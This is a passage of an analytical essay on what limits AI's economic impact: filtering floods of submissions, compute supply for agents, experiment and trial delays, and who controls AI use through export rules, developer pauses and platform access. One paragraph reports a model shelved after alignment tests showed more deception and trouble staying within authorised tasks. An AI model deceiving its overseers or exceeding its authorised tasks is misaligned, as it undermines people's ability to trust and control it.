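As AI gets better at finding flaws, more of the reports will be true, but maintainers won't necessarily have less work, because a true report needs a fix, a test and a new release, while a false one can just be rejected. If a project confirms ten flaws a month and fixes eight, its backlog grows by 24 a year, and better filtering won't help. The project needs more people or agents to write fixes, and a maintainer with time to accept them. In Anthropic's project with Theorem, Claude fixed bugs as well as finding them, so the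 same tools can increase both the number of flaws found and the number fixed. Each project can check whether fixes are keeping up by comparing how many flaws it confirms and fixes each month.

### Fees, caps, identity checks and closed doors

Freelancer.com limits how many bids members can send and charges for a higher limit. A free member can send 6 bids a month, a member who pays $4.99 can send 50, and one who pays $8.95 can send 100. The paid plans cost only about ten cents a bid, but the free limit is severe. In Cui and colleagues' data, workers sent about 186 bids for each job they won. At that rate, a free member would wait two and a half years for a first job. Careful workers surely do better than the average, which includes people who bid on everything. Still, the rule is hardest on new workers without money to spare. The $8.95 plan also included the AI writing tool that caused the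 flood of bids.

A higher fee would stop more weak applications, but $5 is trivial for some people and a day's food for others. A gatekeeper could instead take a deposit and return it to anyone who made a serious attempt, but someone would then have to decide which attempts were serious, which also takes attention.

Upload caps without a fee treat rich and poor alike, but the right level is hard to choose. Amazon limits how many books an author can upload in a day. News reports in 2023 put the limit at three, which still allows more than 1,000 books a year, and monthly releases have kept rising since. Pixiv restricted mass uploads in May 2023. Before that, the average illustrator who joined with AI posted about 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. A monthly cap of 12 would have restricted many AI users, but also the most productive 1% of human illustrators.

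Anyone who can open a second account can get around a cap. Shahidi and colleagues therefore discuss ways to prove that each account belongs to a different person, including iris scans. Such checks make caps work, but they don't stop a person from handing their account to an agent. They also exclude people who lack the right documents or don't want to give a company an iris scan. Another way to make senders contribute is the ICLR conference's rule that submitting authors supply a reviewer, but this suits only fields where senders are qualified to judge submissions.

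Refusing all submissions is the most reliable remedy and the bluntest. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions for about three weeks in early 2023 after receiving hundreds of machine-written stories, so honest writers had to wait too. The stock-image marketplace kept AI images out of only some markets. That protects human artists in those markets but gives buyers there less choice, and it depends on honest labels. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text but doesn't show the disclosure to buyers, so readers can't use it to choose.

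AI filters shut out fewer people, but they have to become more accurate as the number of bad submissions grows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions are good, and a filter classifies 99% of the good ones and 99% of the bad ones correctly. It passes nearly all of the good ones and about ten bad ones. If the number of bad submissions rises to 20,000, it passes about 200 of them, and only one in five of the submissions that reach a person is good. A filter's mistakes also matter more when everyone uses the same one. A good applicant rejected by one employer's filter can try elsewhere, but if all employers use that filter, the applicant may not get an interview anywhere.

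Capping the number of messages a person can send can also make each one a better signal of interest. Since 2006 the American Economic Association has let each new economist on the job market send a special expression of interest to only two employers. AI can improve the wording but can't raise the limit, so the messages still show employers who is really interested. Employers still have to assess ability, for instance with a short paid trial. For most gatekeepers, a small free allowance seems a better starting point than a fee, because everyone gets the same number of chances. It fails where one person may have many important things to report, as with security flaws.

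### Assistants that can read everything

AI assistants could read every book, application and letter on a person's behalf, so it might seem that attention will soon stop being scarce. By Simon's rule, such assistants can save attention because they can take in far more than they pass on. Shahidi and colleagues examine the idea in a chapter for a volume on the economics of transformative AI. The "Coasean" in the chapter's title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets, such as finding partners and agreeing on terms, shape how firms are organised. AI agents can greatly reduce those costs, for example by comparing every phone contract or negotiating with a hundred landlords at once, months before the person needs a flat.

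However, agents also make it easier to send messages. If every tenant's agent contacts a hundred landlords, most of the messages will come to nothing, and the landlords' inboxes will fill up. The landlords will then need agents too. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that agents could make markets work better or overwhelm them, depending on the rules. The chapter relies mostly on reasoning rather than measurement, and one of its authors works for Amazon, which has an interest in how shopping agents develop.

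Even a perfect filter saves only the time that people spend filtering. Suppose someone spends ten hours a week on books, including two hours choosing what to read. An assistant that chose perfectly would raise their reading time from eight hours to ten, or by 25%, and they would probably read better books. But if authors publish three times as many books, the average book still loses more than half its readers. AI assistants could read the books too, but that would do little for an author who wants human readers.

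An assistant also has to know what the person wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, which are quick to explain, while a buyer cares about light, noise, schools, the commute and many things they notice only when they visit. Assistants should therefore save people the most attention when the goal is simple, as with the phone contract. They may also help buyers, for example by pointing out that someone keeps choosing houses near parks, but the buyer still has to look at some houses.

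Senders will also try to influence the assistants. Companies already adapt their web pages for language models, much as they did for search engines. A shopping platform that supplies the assistant could steer customers towards its own products, while a customer's own assistant has less reason to do so but may get worse access to the platform. The Shorenstein Center essay *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* expects power to move to whoever controls what assistants pass on, and eventually to whoever shapes what people think to ask, though it acknowledges that the full version of this shift may never arrive. The nearer risk is that people who read only what an assistant selects can't easily tell what it left out.

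People can delegate agreement to an assistant, but it is harder than delegating reading. A homeowner in the city could tell an assistant to accept any free pipe replacement that takes less than a day. The city would then get an answer within seconds, instead of waiting up to fifteen days for the batch. The owner still has to think about the rule, but if many such letters arrive, that takes much less attention than considering each one. If the crew then finds that it has to cut down the old apple tree in the front garden to reach the pipe, someone will have to ask the owner, because the rule doesn't cover that.

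## Computing power, experiments, construction and permission

After every owner has agreed, the city still needs a permit, a crew, and chips to run its agents, and more human attention would not supply any of them.

### How many agents the chips can run

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The number of agents that can run at once is roughly

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip / tokens per second per agent,

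as long as there is enough electricity for the chips.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the supply of tokens from 48,000 racks of Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Each rack holds 72 chips. The estimate assumes that all the racks run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

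| Tokens the model reads for every 1,000 it writes | Tokens written per second, all racks | Most users served at once | Most users per rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 12,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 300 |

AI chips have to hold the model, and everything each agent has read, in fast memory, so an agent that has to keep a large program in view uses about forty times as much of a rack as someone having a short conversation. Factories can't make this memory quickly enough, and *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) identifies it as the bottleneck in producing AI chips. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

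A rack of this kind draws roughly 130 kilowatts. If it runs 300 agents, each uses about 430 watts before cooling, so a gigawatt could power a little over two million of them. Epoch AI estimates that one data center Anthropic uses, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion. Even with enough money, construction and permission limit how quickly computing power can grow. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power projects completed in 2023 had typically applied to join the grid nearly five years earlier.

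People who rent compute are usually limited by their budget. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) reports what agents cost on whole physics research tasks, and it is easy to calculate from this the cost of running one all year.

| Model | Average time per task | Average cost per task | Cost per hour | Cost of running all year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 1.73 hours | $26.91 | $15.60 | $136,000 |
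| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.79 hours | $5.33 | $3.00 | $26,000 |

A million dollars a year pays for seven of the first or 38 of the second. Checking an Astra result costs more than the compute if a physicist earning $60 an hour spends more than 27 minutes on it. The median Astra task cost $15.24, but one in twenty cost more than $90, so a laboratory that budgets from the median will run out of money.

### Whether supply is keeping up

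In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. At these growth rates, if supply starts at the 6 billion tokens a second in the middle row of the first table, demand would overtake it after about five months on the high estimate of demand and about three years on the low one.

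The high estimate of 4 billion comes from multiplying the $300 of tokens that some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to use each day by the number of software developers worldwide who use AI daily. It is probably too high, because $300 is the most those engineers can spend. However, demand may already exceed supply for agents that read 128,000 tokens at a time.

The gap is smaller in newer figures but has not closed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips, and found that capacity for running agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described chip demand as exceeding supply in November 2026. Samsung expects the memory shortage to worsen in 2027 because new factories have yet to open, according to Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack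 400 GB of Memory*.

When compute is short, users face high prices, slow answers and usage caps. But caps alone are weak evidence of a shortage, because a company that sells unlimited-sounding subscriptions at a flat price would need them even if it had plenty of chips. So the 39% of developers in Wu's survey who often hit a limit may have been short of money rather than compute.

Efficiency gains are making AI much cheaper to use. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $27 physics task would cost about $2 in a year. But people respond to lower costs by giving agents bigger jobs. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which coding agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as chat and simpler coding tasks.

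The memory that factories ship through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million of today's best agents running at once, if companies build enough data centers to house it. An agent can work 168 hours a week, so even the lower number would work as many hours as 139 million people with 40-hour weeks. If these estimates are roughly right, compute will limit how many agents the world can run, but many organisations will run out of well-specified tasks or reviewers before they run out of compute.

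### Whether AI researchers need more chips for experiments

AI companies need compute both to run AI researchers and to run the experiments those researchers propose. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day. If AI matched expert researchers and took as much compute to run as today's models, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

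Those 20 million would share the chips left over for experiments. How much they could achieve depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. As with other inputs, limited compute puts a ceiling on what they can achieve only if σ is below 1. Above 1, enough researchers can make up for scarce experiments by designing them better.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and they measured how strongly the companies shifted towards it. They got two opposite answers:

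- When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58. Companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee for every 1% that compute became cheaper relative to wages. With a σ that high, there is no ceiling.
- When they counted experiments close to the size of the newest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically no different from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

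The answers differ because a unit of compute cost less each year, but models grew so fast that an experiment on a full-sized model cost more.

Both estimates use the same 27 data points, and one of the main quantities is largely a guess. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs used 10%. The two sources may define research differently. A wrong ratio doesn't bias the estimates of σ as long as the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

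The 2026 papers do not give a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a σ below 1 between research tasks and leaves out compute for experiments.

A ceiling may also be quite high. Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with a σ of about 0.7, as in US manufacturing, AI software could improve at most about six times faster than today. At that rate, ten years of progress would take less than two, at least until ideas became harder to find.

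The number of full-sized experiments may be shrinking. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The compute used to train the best language models has grown faster, at about fivefold a year. A company whose research compute grew only as fast as global capacity could therefore run about a third fewer full-sized experiments each year. The leading companies are probably adding compute faster than that, since Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and the amount of compute each dollar buys is also rising.

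AI already adds a lot of research labour. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026) argues that this implies each researcher's output has more than doubled. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% and rising.

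Companies could settle much of the dispute by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues admit that this is expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is too small a change to be informative. If labour and compute matter equally, twice the researchers would produce 33% more progress with a σ of 0.5 and 47% more with a σ of 2.58, and few managers can guess that precisely. It would be better to ask about ten times the researchers, which would multiply progress by 1.8 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

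More chips would not remove every delay. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and some research steps can't start until others have finished.

### Calculations and laboratory tests

Outside AI research, some fields need far more experiments than others. Theoretical physics often needs none until late in the process. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from physicists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run programs, got 49 right. The 50 attempts cost $116.28 in total, or about $2.33 each.

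The physicists had first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found mistakes in their own solutions. Recalculating settled who was right, and nobody had to build anything.

These problems came with a known method and a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists also have to construct theories and decide which questions to ask. They find current agents poor at choosing problems and at switching to an easier one when stuck. Eventually someone also has to compare the theory with nature, which may take a telescope or a particle accelerator.

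An AI model can design a protein to attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus, but a laboratory then has to make and test the protein to find out whether it attaches.

If 11% of a model's protein designs attach to their targets, and each design succeeds or fails independently, the laboratory needs about nine tests for each success on average, and about 26 to have a 95% chance of at least one. A million more designs of the same quality wouldn't change those numbers. A model whose designs attached 22% of the time would reduce the 26 tests to about 12, so better AI can replace some laboratory work. But a protein that attaches to its target may still be toxic, or the body may destroy it within minutes.

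### How long clinical trials take

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in many more patients. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association, measured how long these phases took from 2011 to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021).

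| Stage | Average length |
| --- | --- |
| Phase I | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | 3.3 years |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years |
| Total | 10.5 years |

Only 7.9% of the drugs that entered Phase I trials reached approval. The data predate today's AI models, so they are a baseline for judging AI's effect.

In drug development, AI has mostly shortened the work before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both a biological target and a drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. The company went from choosing the target to the first human trial in under 30 months, a process that often takes twice as long. The drug then had to go through the same trial phases as any other.

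AI could also save time by proposing drugs that fail less often. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase I, compared with about half of all drugs in the trade association's data. In Phase II, 4 of 10 had passed, compared with 29%. Ten drugs are too few to tell whether AI helps at that stage, since the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. A larger benefit in Phase I than in Phase II would make sense, because AI can learn from existing data which molecules tend to be toxic, while much less is known about which targets a drug should act on to cure a disease.

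Paperwork is easier to speed up, but using AI to save ten weeks of report writing would shorten the 10.5 years by less than 2%.

### Which days the city can buy

The last stage of the pipe project, permits and digging, takes 30 days. Suppose the permit takes 8 of those days, digging and laying the pipe takes 20, and the concrete over the trench takes 2 to harden. When agents draft the plan in 3 days, the whole batch takes 73 days.

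| Part of the work | Days now | Days after the change | What the city would change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners' consent | 15 | 5 | Pay an official to visit the owners |
| Digging permit | 8 | 3 | Change the rules so that one permit covers the whole programme |
| Digging and laying pipe | 20 | 10 | Pay for a second crew |
| Hardening | 2 | 2 | Nothing |

Money alone brings the batch down to 53 days, and the new permit rule brings it to 48. The permit still takes 3 days so that the gas and electricity companies can mark their lines and the crew doesn't hit them.

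The city can finish more batches a year without spending anything. If officials apply for the next permit while the crew is still digging, the crew never waits for paperwork, and the city completes a batch every 22 days instead of every 30. A second crew would cut digging and hardening to 12 days, but checking the plans takes 15, so plan checking would again be the limit.

Changing the law can also remove the wait for consent. In 2019 Newark, New Jersey, where most residents rent, passed an ordinance that let crews replace lead pipes without the owner's permission. The city replaced about 23,000 pipes in under three years. The ordinance was only part of the reason, because Newark also borrowed enough money to do the work for free and hired many crews. The ordinance did stop absent landlords from delaying the work for their tenants, but it also gave owners less say over their property.

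### Two predictions about how much these limits matter

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an early list of such limits in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He asked what would hold back an AI system cleverer than any human expert, and named five things:

1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and people take time to build things.
2. Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
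3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
4. People impose constraints, including laws, the need to avoid harming anyone, and habits that are hard to change.
5. Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expected these limits to matter most at first. He argued that AI would eventually find ways around many of them, perhaps by inventing a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. At the trial lengths above, a drug that entered Phase I at the start of that period would on average still be waiting for approval at the end of it, so the prediction depends on much faster trials.

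He argued for that too, saying that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The standard formula for the size of a trial supports this. To detect an effect of d standard deviations with the usual reliability, researchers need about 16/d² patients in each of two groups. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 800 patients in total, and one four times as strong needs 50. If hospitals can enrol 20 patients a month, enrolment takes 40 months for the weak drug and less than three for the stronger one. But a small trial can easily miss a rare side effect, and it still takes as long to find out whether a stronger drug's benefit lasts.

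Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their expectation that the economic and social effects will unfold "on the timescale of decades". Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products, which depends on people and organisations changing how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

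Narayanan and Kapoor also think some of the slowness is desirable. A later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that many limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, external to the systems. Benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, which gives institutions time to shape them.

Adoption has been quick in some places. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed US adults, published in August, one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. The first figure is hard to reconcile with a delay of decades, but it comes from a company that builds the tools, controls the whole process and can undo most mistakes. The second shows that many people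 use AI, but not that their employers have reorganised around it. Neither figure is much evidence about hospitals or building sites, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest.

The precedent of factory electrification might also mislead. Refitting an old factory took decades, but a new one could have electric motors from the start. If companies designed around AI can replace older ones, the change could be much faster, except where a regulator or a landowner has to agree.

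### Ways around the delays

The cheapest way to get more from scarce experiments is to choose them better. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and one in ten works. If AI chose better ideas and three in ten worked, the laboratory would make three times as many discoveries with the same equipment. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI already predicts better than experts which AI research ideas will succeed. Smaller experiments also help. A company that learned to draw the same conclusions from models a tenth of the size could test about ten times as many ideas on the same chips.

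Simulation can replace a physical test when people understand the system well, as engineers understand how water flows through a pipe. Nobody can yet calculate everything a new drug will do in the body, and a simulation would leave out whatever its builders don't know. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI researchers working inside a data center could invent learning methods that need no more examples than a person does, and that a few months would then be enough to collect the data for most jobs. Such methods would reduce the data needed, but they couldn't show the five-year effects of a drug that people have taken for only five months.

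Robots have to be manufactured first, but they can then run a laboratory at night. A laboratory that works 24 hours a day instead of 8 can perform up to three times as many experiments, although each one takes just as long if it has to wait for cells to grow. On building sites, robots would add to the number of crews, one of the things the city is short of.

Covid vaccines were developed quickly mainly because steps ran in parallel. Pfizer and BioNTech began human trials in April 2020, and the US authorised their vaccine in December. The trial phases overlapped, regulators reviewed data as they came in, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The final trial couldn't finish until enough participants had caught the virus, which happened quickly because it enrolled some 43,000 people during a pandemic. But the US regulator also required about two months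 of safety data after the second dose, and enrolling more people could not have shortened that period.

Much of this speed came from spending money that companies normally prefer not to risk. If a drug has a 30% chance of passing Phase II, starting Phase III early wastes the later trial 70% of the time. Better predictions from AI would make starting early more attractive.

### Delays fixed by nature and delays fixed by policy

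One way to separate the two kinds of delay is to imagine that every official and owner agreed today and money were unlimited. Any delay that remained would be due to nature or present technology.

| Undertaking | Would remain | Would disappear or shrink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running more agents | Months to manufacture each batch of chips, and years to build factories | Waits for permits and for a grid connection |
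| Testing a protein | Time for cells to grow and make it | Waits for a free laboratory |
| Testing a drug | Time for benefits and side effects to appear | Gaps between phases, slow enrolment, part of the review |
| Replacing lead pipes | Time to dig and for concrete to harden | Waits for permits, consent and a free crew |

New technology can move an item out of the middle column, as quick-setting concrete does. Some natural delays come after the work is finished. Lead has a half-life of about a month in the blood, so the city has to wait several months after replacing a pipe to see how far children's blood lead levels have fallen. The lead stored in their bones takes longer to clear.

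Some of the items in the last column serve a purpose. A regulator's follow-up period is a policy, but regulators chose it because side effects take time to appear, and a shorter period would let more harmful drugs through. A fair assessment of a delay compares the harm it prevents with the harm it causes. This is easy for the three days the gas company takes to mark its lines, because the city loses three days per batch and avoids the risk of a gas explosion. It is much harder for a drug trial, where the patients a longer trial protects are different people from those who die waiting for the drug.

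## Who decides what AI systems work on

People choose what AI systems work on, just as they choose the delays that permit rules and follow-up periods impose. The *allocation of AI activity* is how available AI work is divided among purposes and users, together with the decisions that produce that division. Many people and organizations make these decisions. Before an agent can compare two old pipe maps for the city, a government has to let someone buy the chips, a cloud company has to rent them out, a developer has to release the model, a website has to let the agent in, and the city has to pay.

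| Who | What they can grant, refuse or redirect | What limits them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | Chip exports, model releases, public money | Courts, elections, suppliers in other countries |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Chips, or time on them | Contracts, export rules, rival suppliers |
| AI developers | Access to models, usage caps, compute for their own research | Competitors, investors, freely downloadable models |
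| Platforms | Agents' entry to a website or its data | Customers who want to use agents, competition law |
| Employers | Budgets and approved tools | Staff with private accounts, the need for results |
| Individual users | The task and any corrections | Budget, skill and attention |
| Agents | The choice and order of subtasks | Instructions, permissions, checks by people |

One way to compare these powers is to estimate how long the work would stop if each party refused to cooperate. If the developer withdrew its model, the city might need two days to switch to another. If the website with the state's property records blocked agents, clerks might need three weeks to copy the records by hand. If the council cancelled the budget, the work would end. The council therefore has the most control over this project and the developer has the least.

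This refusal test misses influence that doesn't involve refusing, such as a model's tendency to suggest the cheapest option first. It also assumes that everyone else carries on as before. The city can replace one developer in two days, but it would have no replacement if a government stopped all of them.

### Governments and the chips

US export rules long focused on where chips went. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in another country. McQue (2026) describes this loophole in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote use into line with the existing limits on shipping chips.

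The law firm summary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) sets out the main requirements:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too.
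- Computing power is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022, scores almost 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them. Data centers that work as a linked whole count as one.
- Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
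- Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence as well, unless they go to a qualifying company with its headquarters in the US.

The rule makes cloud companies partly responsible for enforcement, because they have to find out who ultimately owns each customer. A customer that hides its owner well may still get access. The rule also controls only the amount of computing power, so a Chinese company needs a licence above the threshold but not below it, whether it is training a weapons system or a translation program.

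Frequent rule changes also weaken the government's control. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to sell the Nvidia H200 to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. In May BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that overseas branches of Chinese companies need licences as well. The November rule may change again after public comments close on 19 January. Someone planning a data center that takes years to build can't rely on any version of these rules to last.

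### Governments and the models

A government can also act on a model directly, and much faster. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The order barred only foreign nationals (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Anthropic called it disproportionate. The company may have had no quick way to check each user's nationality, which would explain why Americans lost access too.

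The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after a few weeks (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). Combs, in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (2026), raised the suspicion that the motive was political. When officials can act this quickly, outsiders have little chance to judge their reasons before the action causes harm.

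By September the same government was relying on a voluntary accord it had signed with six AI companies, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

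Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants something between the two. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company. The government could block a release, or even a training run, but only through a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary and secret decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports the power to block, but in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) he doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. A procedure would still help, because it would give the company and the public reasons they could dispute.

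### What developers keep for themselves

A developer first has to divide its chips between customers and its own research. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $2 billion on compute to run models for users and $5 billion, or about 70% of the total, on compute for research and training. That share may have changed a lot since then, because customers now use far more compute. When chips run short, the company has to choose between raising prices, tightening usage caps and cutting research, and customers rarely learn how it made the choice.

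Developers also decide when to train the next model. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph that gives the delay as six weeks or more, from November to January. The main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. No incident had prompted the delay.

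Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also paused launches of new models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would delay AI progress. The six-week pause in pretraining came out at only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The waiting periods do much more if companies apply them to every new model:

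| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The pause probably has so little effect because research continues during it. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn. As in the pipe project, a delay at one stage has little effect if useful work continues at the others. A waiting period, by contrast, keeps the newest model out of the research itself, and it applies again each time a better model arrives.

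These are median estimates from one group's model, and the group considers them very uncertain. They also measure only the delay to AI's abilities, and six weeks of security work could be valuable even without any delay. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with Lifland's estimate if the main harm to Anthropic is lost sales from releasing its next product later.

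In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Reuters, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay for customers was short.

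A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally. A waiting period covers some of that internal use, but outsiders can confirm that the company is complying only if someone independent can inspect what it does internally.

All these limits are voluntary, and competition makes them hard to keep. Amodei argues that good practices spread anyway, because companies tend to become interested in a safety practice when recruits cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race towards more powerful AI. Recruitment may well spread practices that are popular and fairly easy to adopt, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

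### Who gets the strongest models first

Some customers get a model that others can't buy. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos Preview model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It instead gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about forty other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

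This was a sensible use of a temporary lead, because a flaw that Microsoft fixes no longer threatens Microsoft's customers. But the developer also chose who would be protected first. A hospital that runs its own old software gained nothing until someone on the list happened to check that software. A developer could reduce the unfairness by publishing its criteria, reserving some places for small organisations, and providing experts to help them use the model.

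### Platforms, budgets and the agent's own choices

A website can block an AI agent even if its user has paid for the best model. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon objected that the agent entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an agent. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally sided with Amazon, distinguishing the customer's permission from Amazon's. Perplexity appealed.

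Both sides have a point. Shops can deal with fraud and mistaken orders more easily when agents identify themselves. But Amazon also sells advertising shown to people who browse, and it has its own shopping assistant, so it may have commercial reasons to refuse other companies' agents. A rule that requires agents to identify themselves, and forbids shops from refusing them merely for working for a competitor, would address both concerns. Shops would probably still look for other reasons to refuse them.

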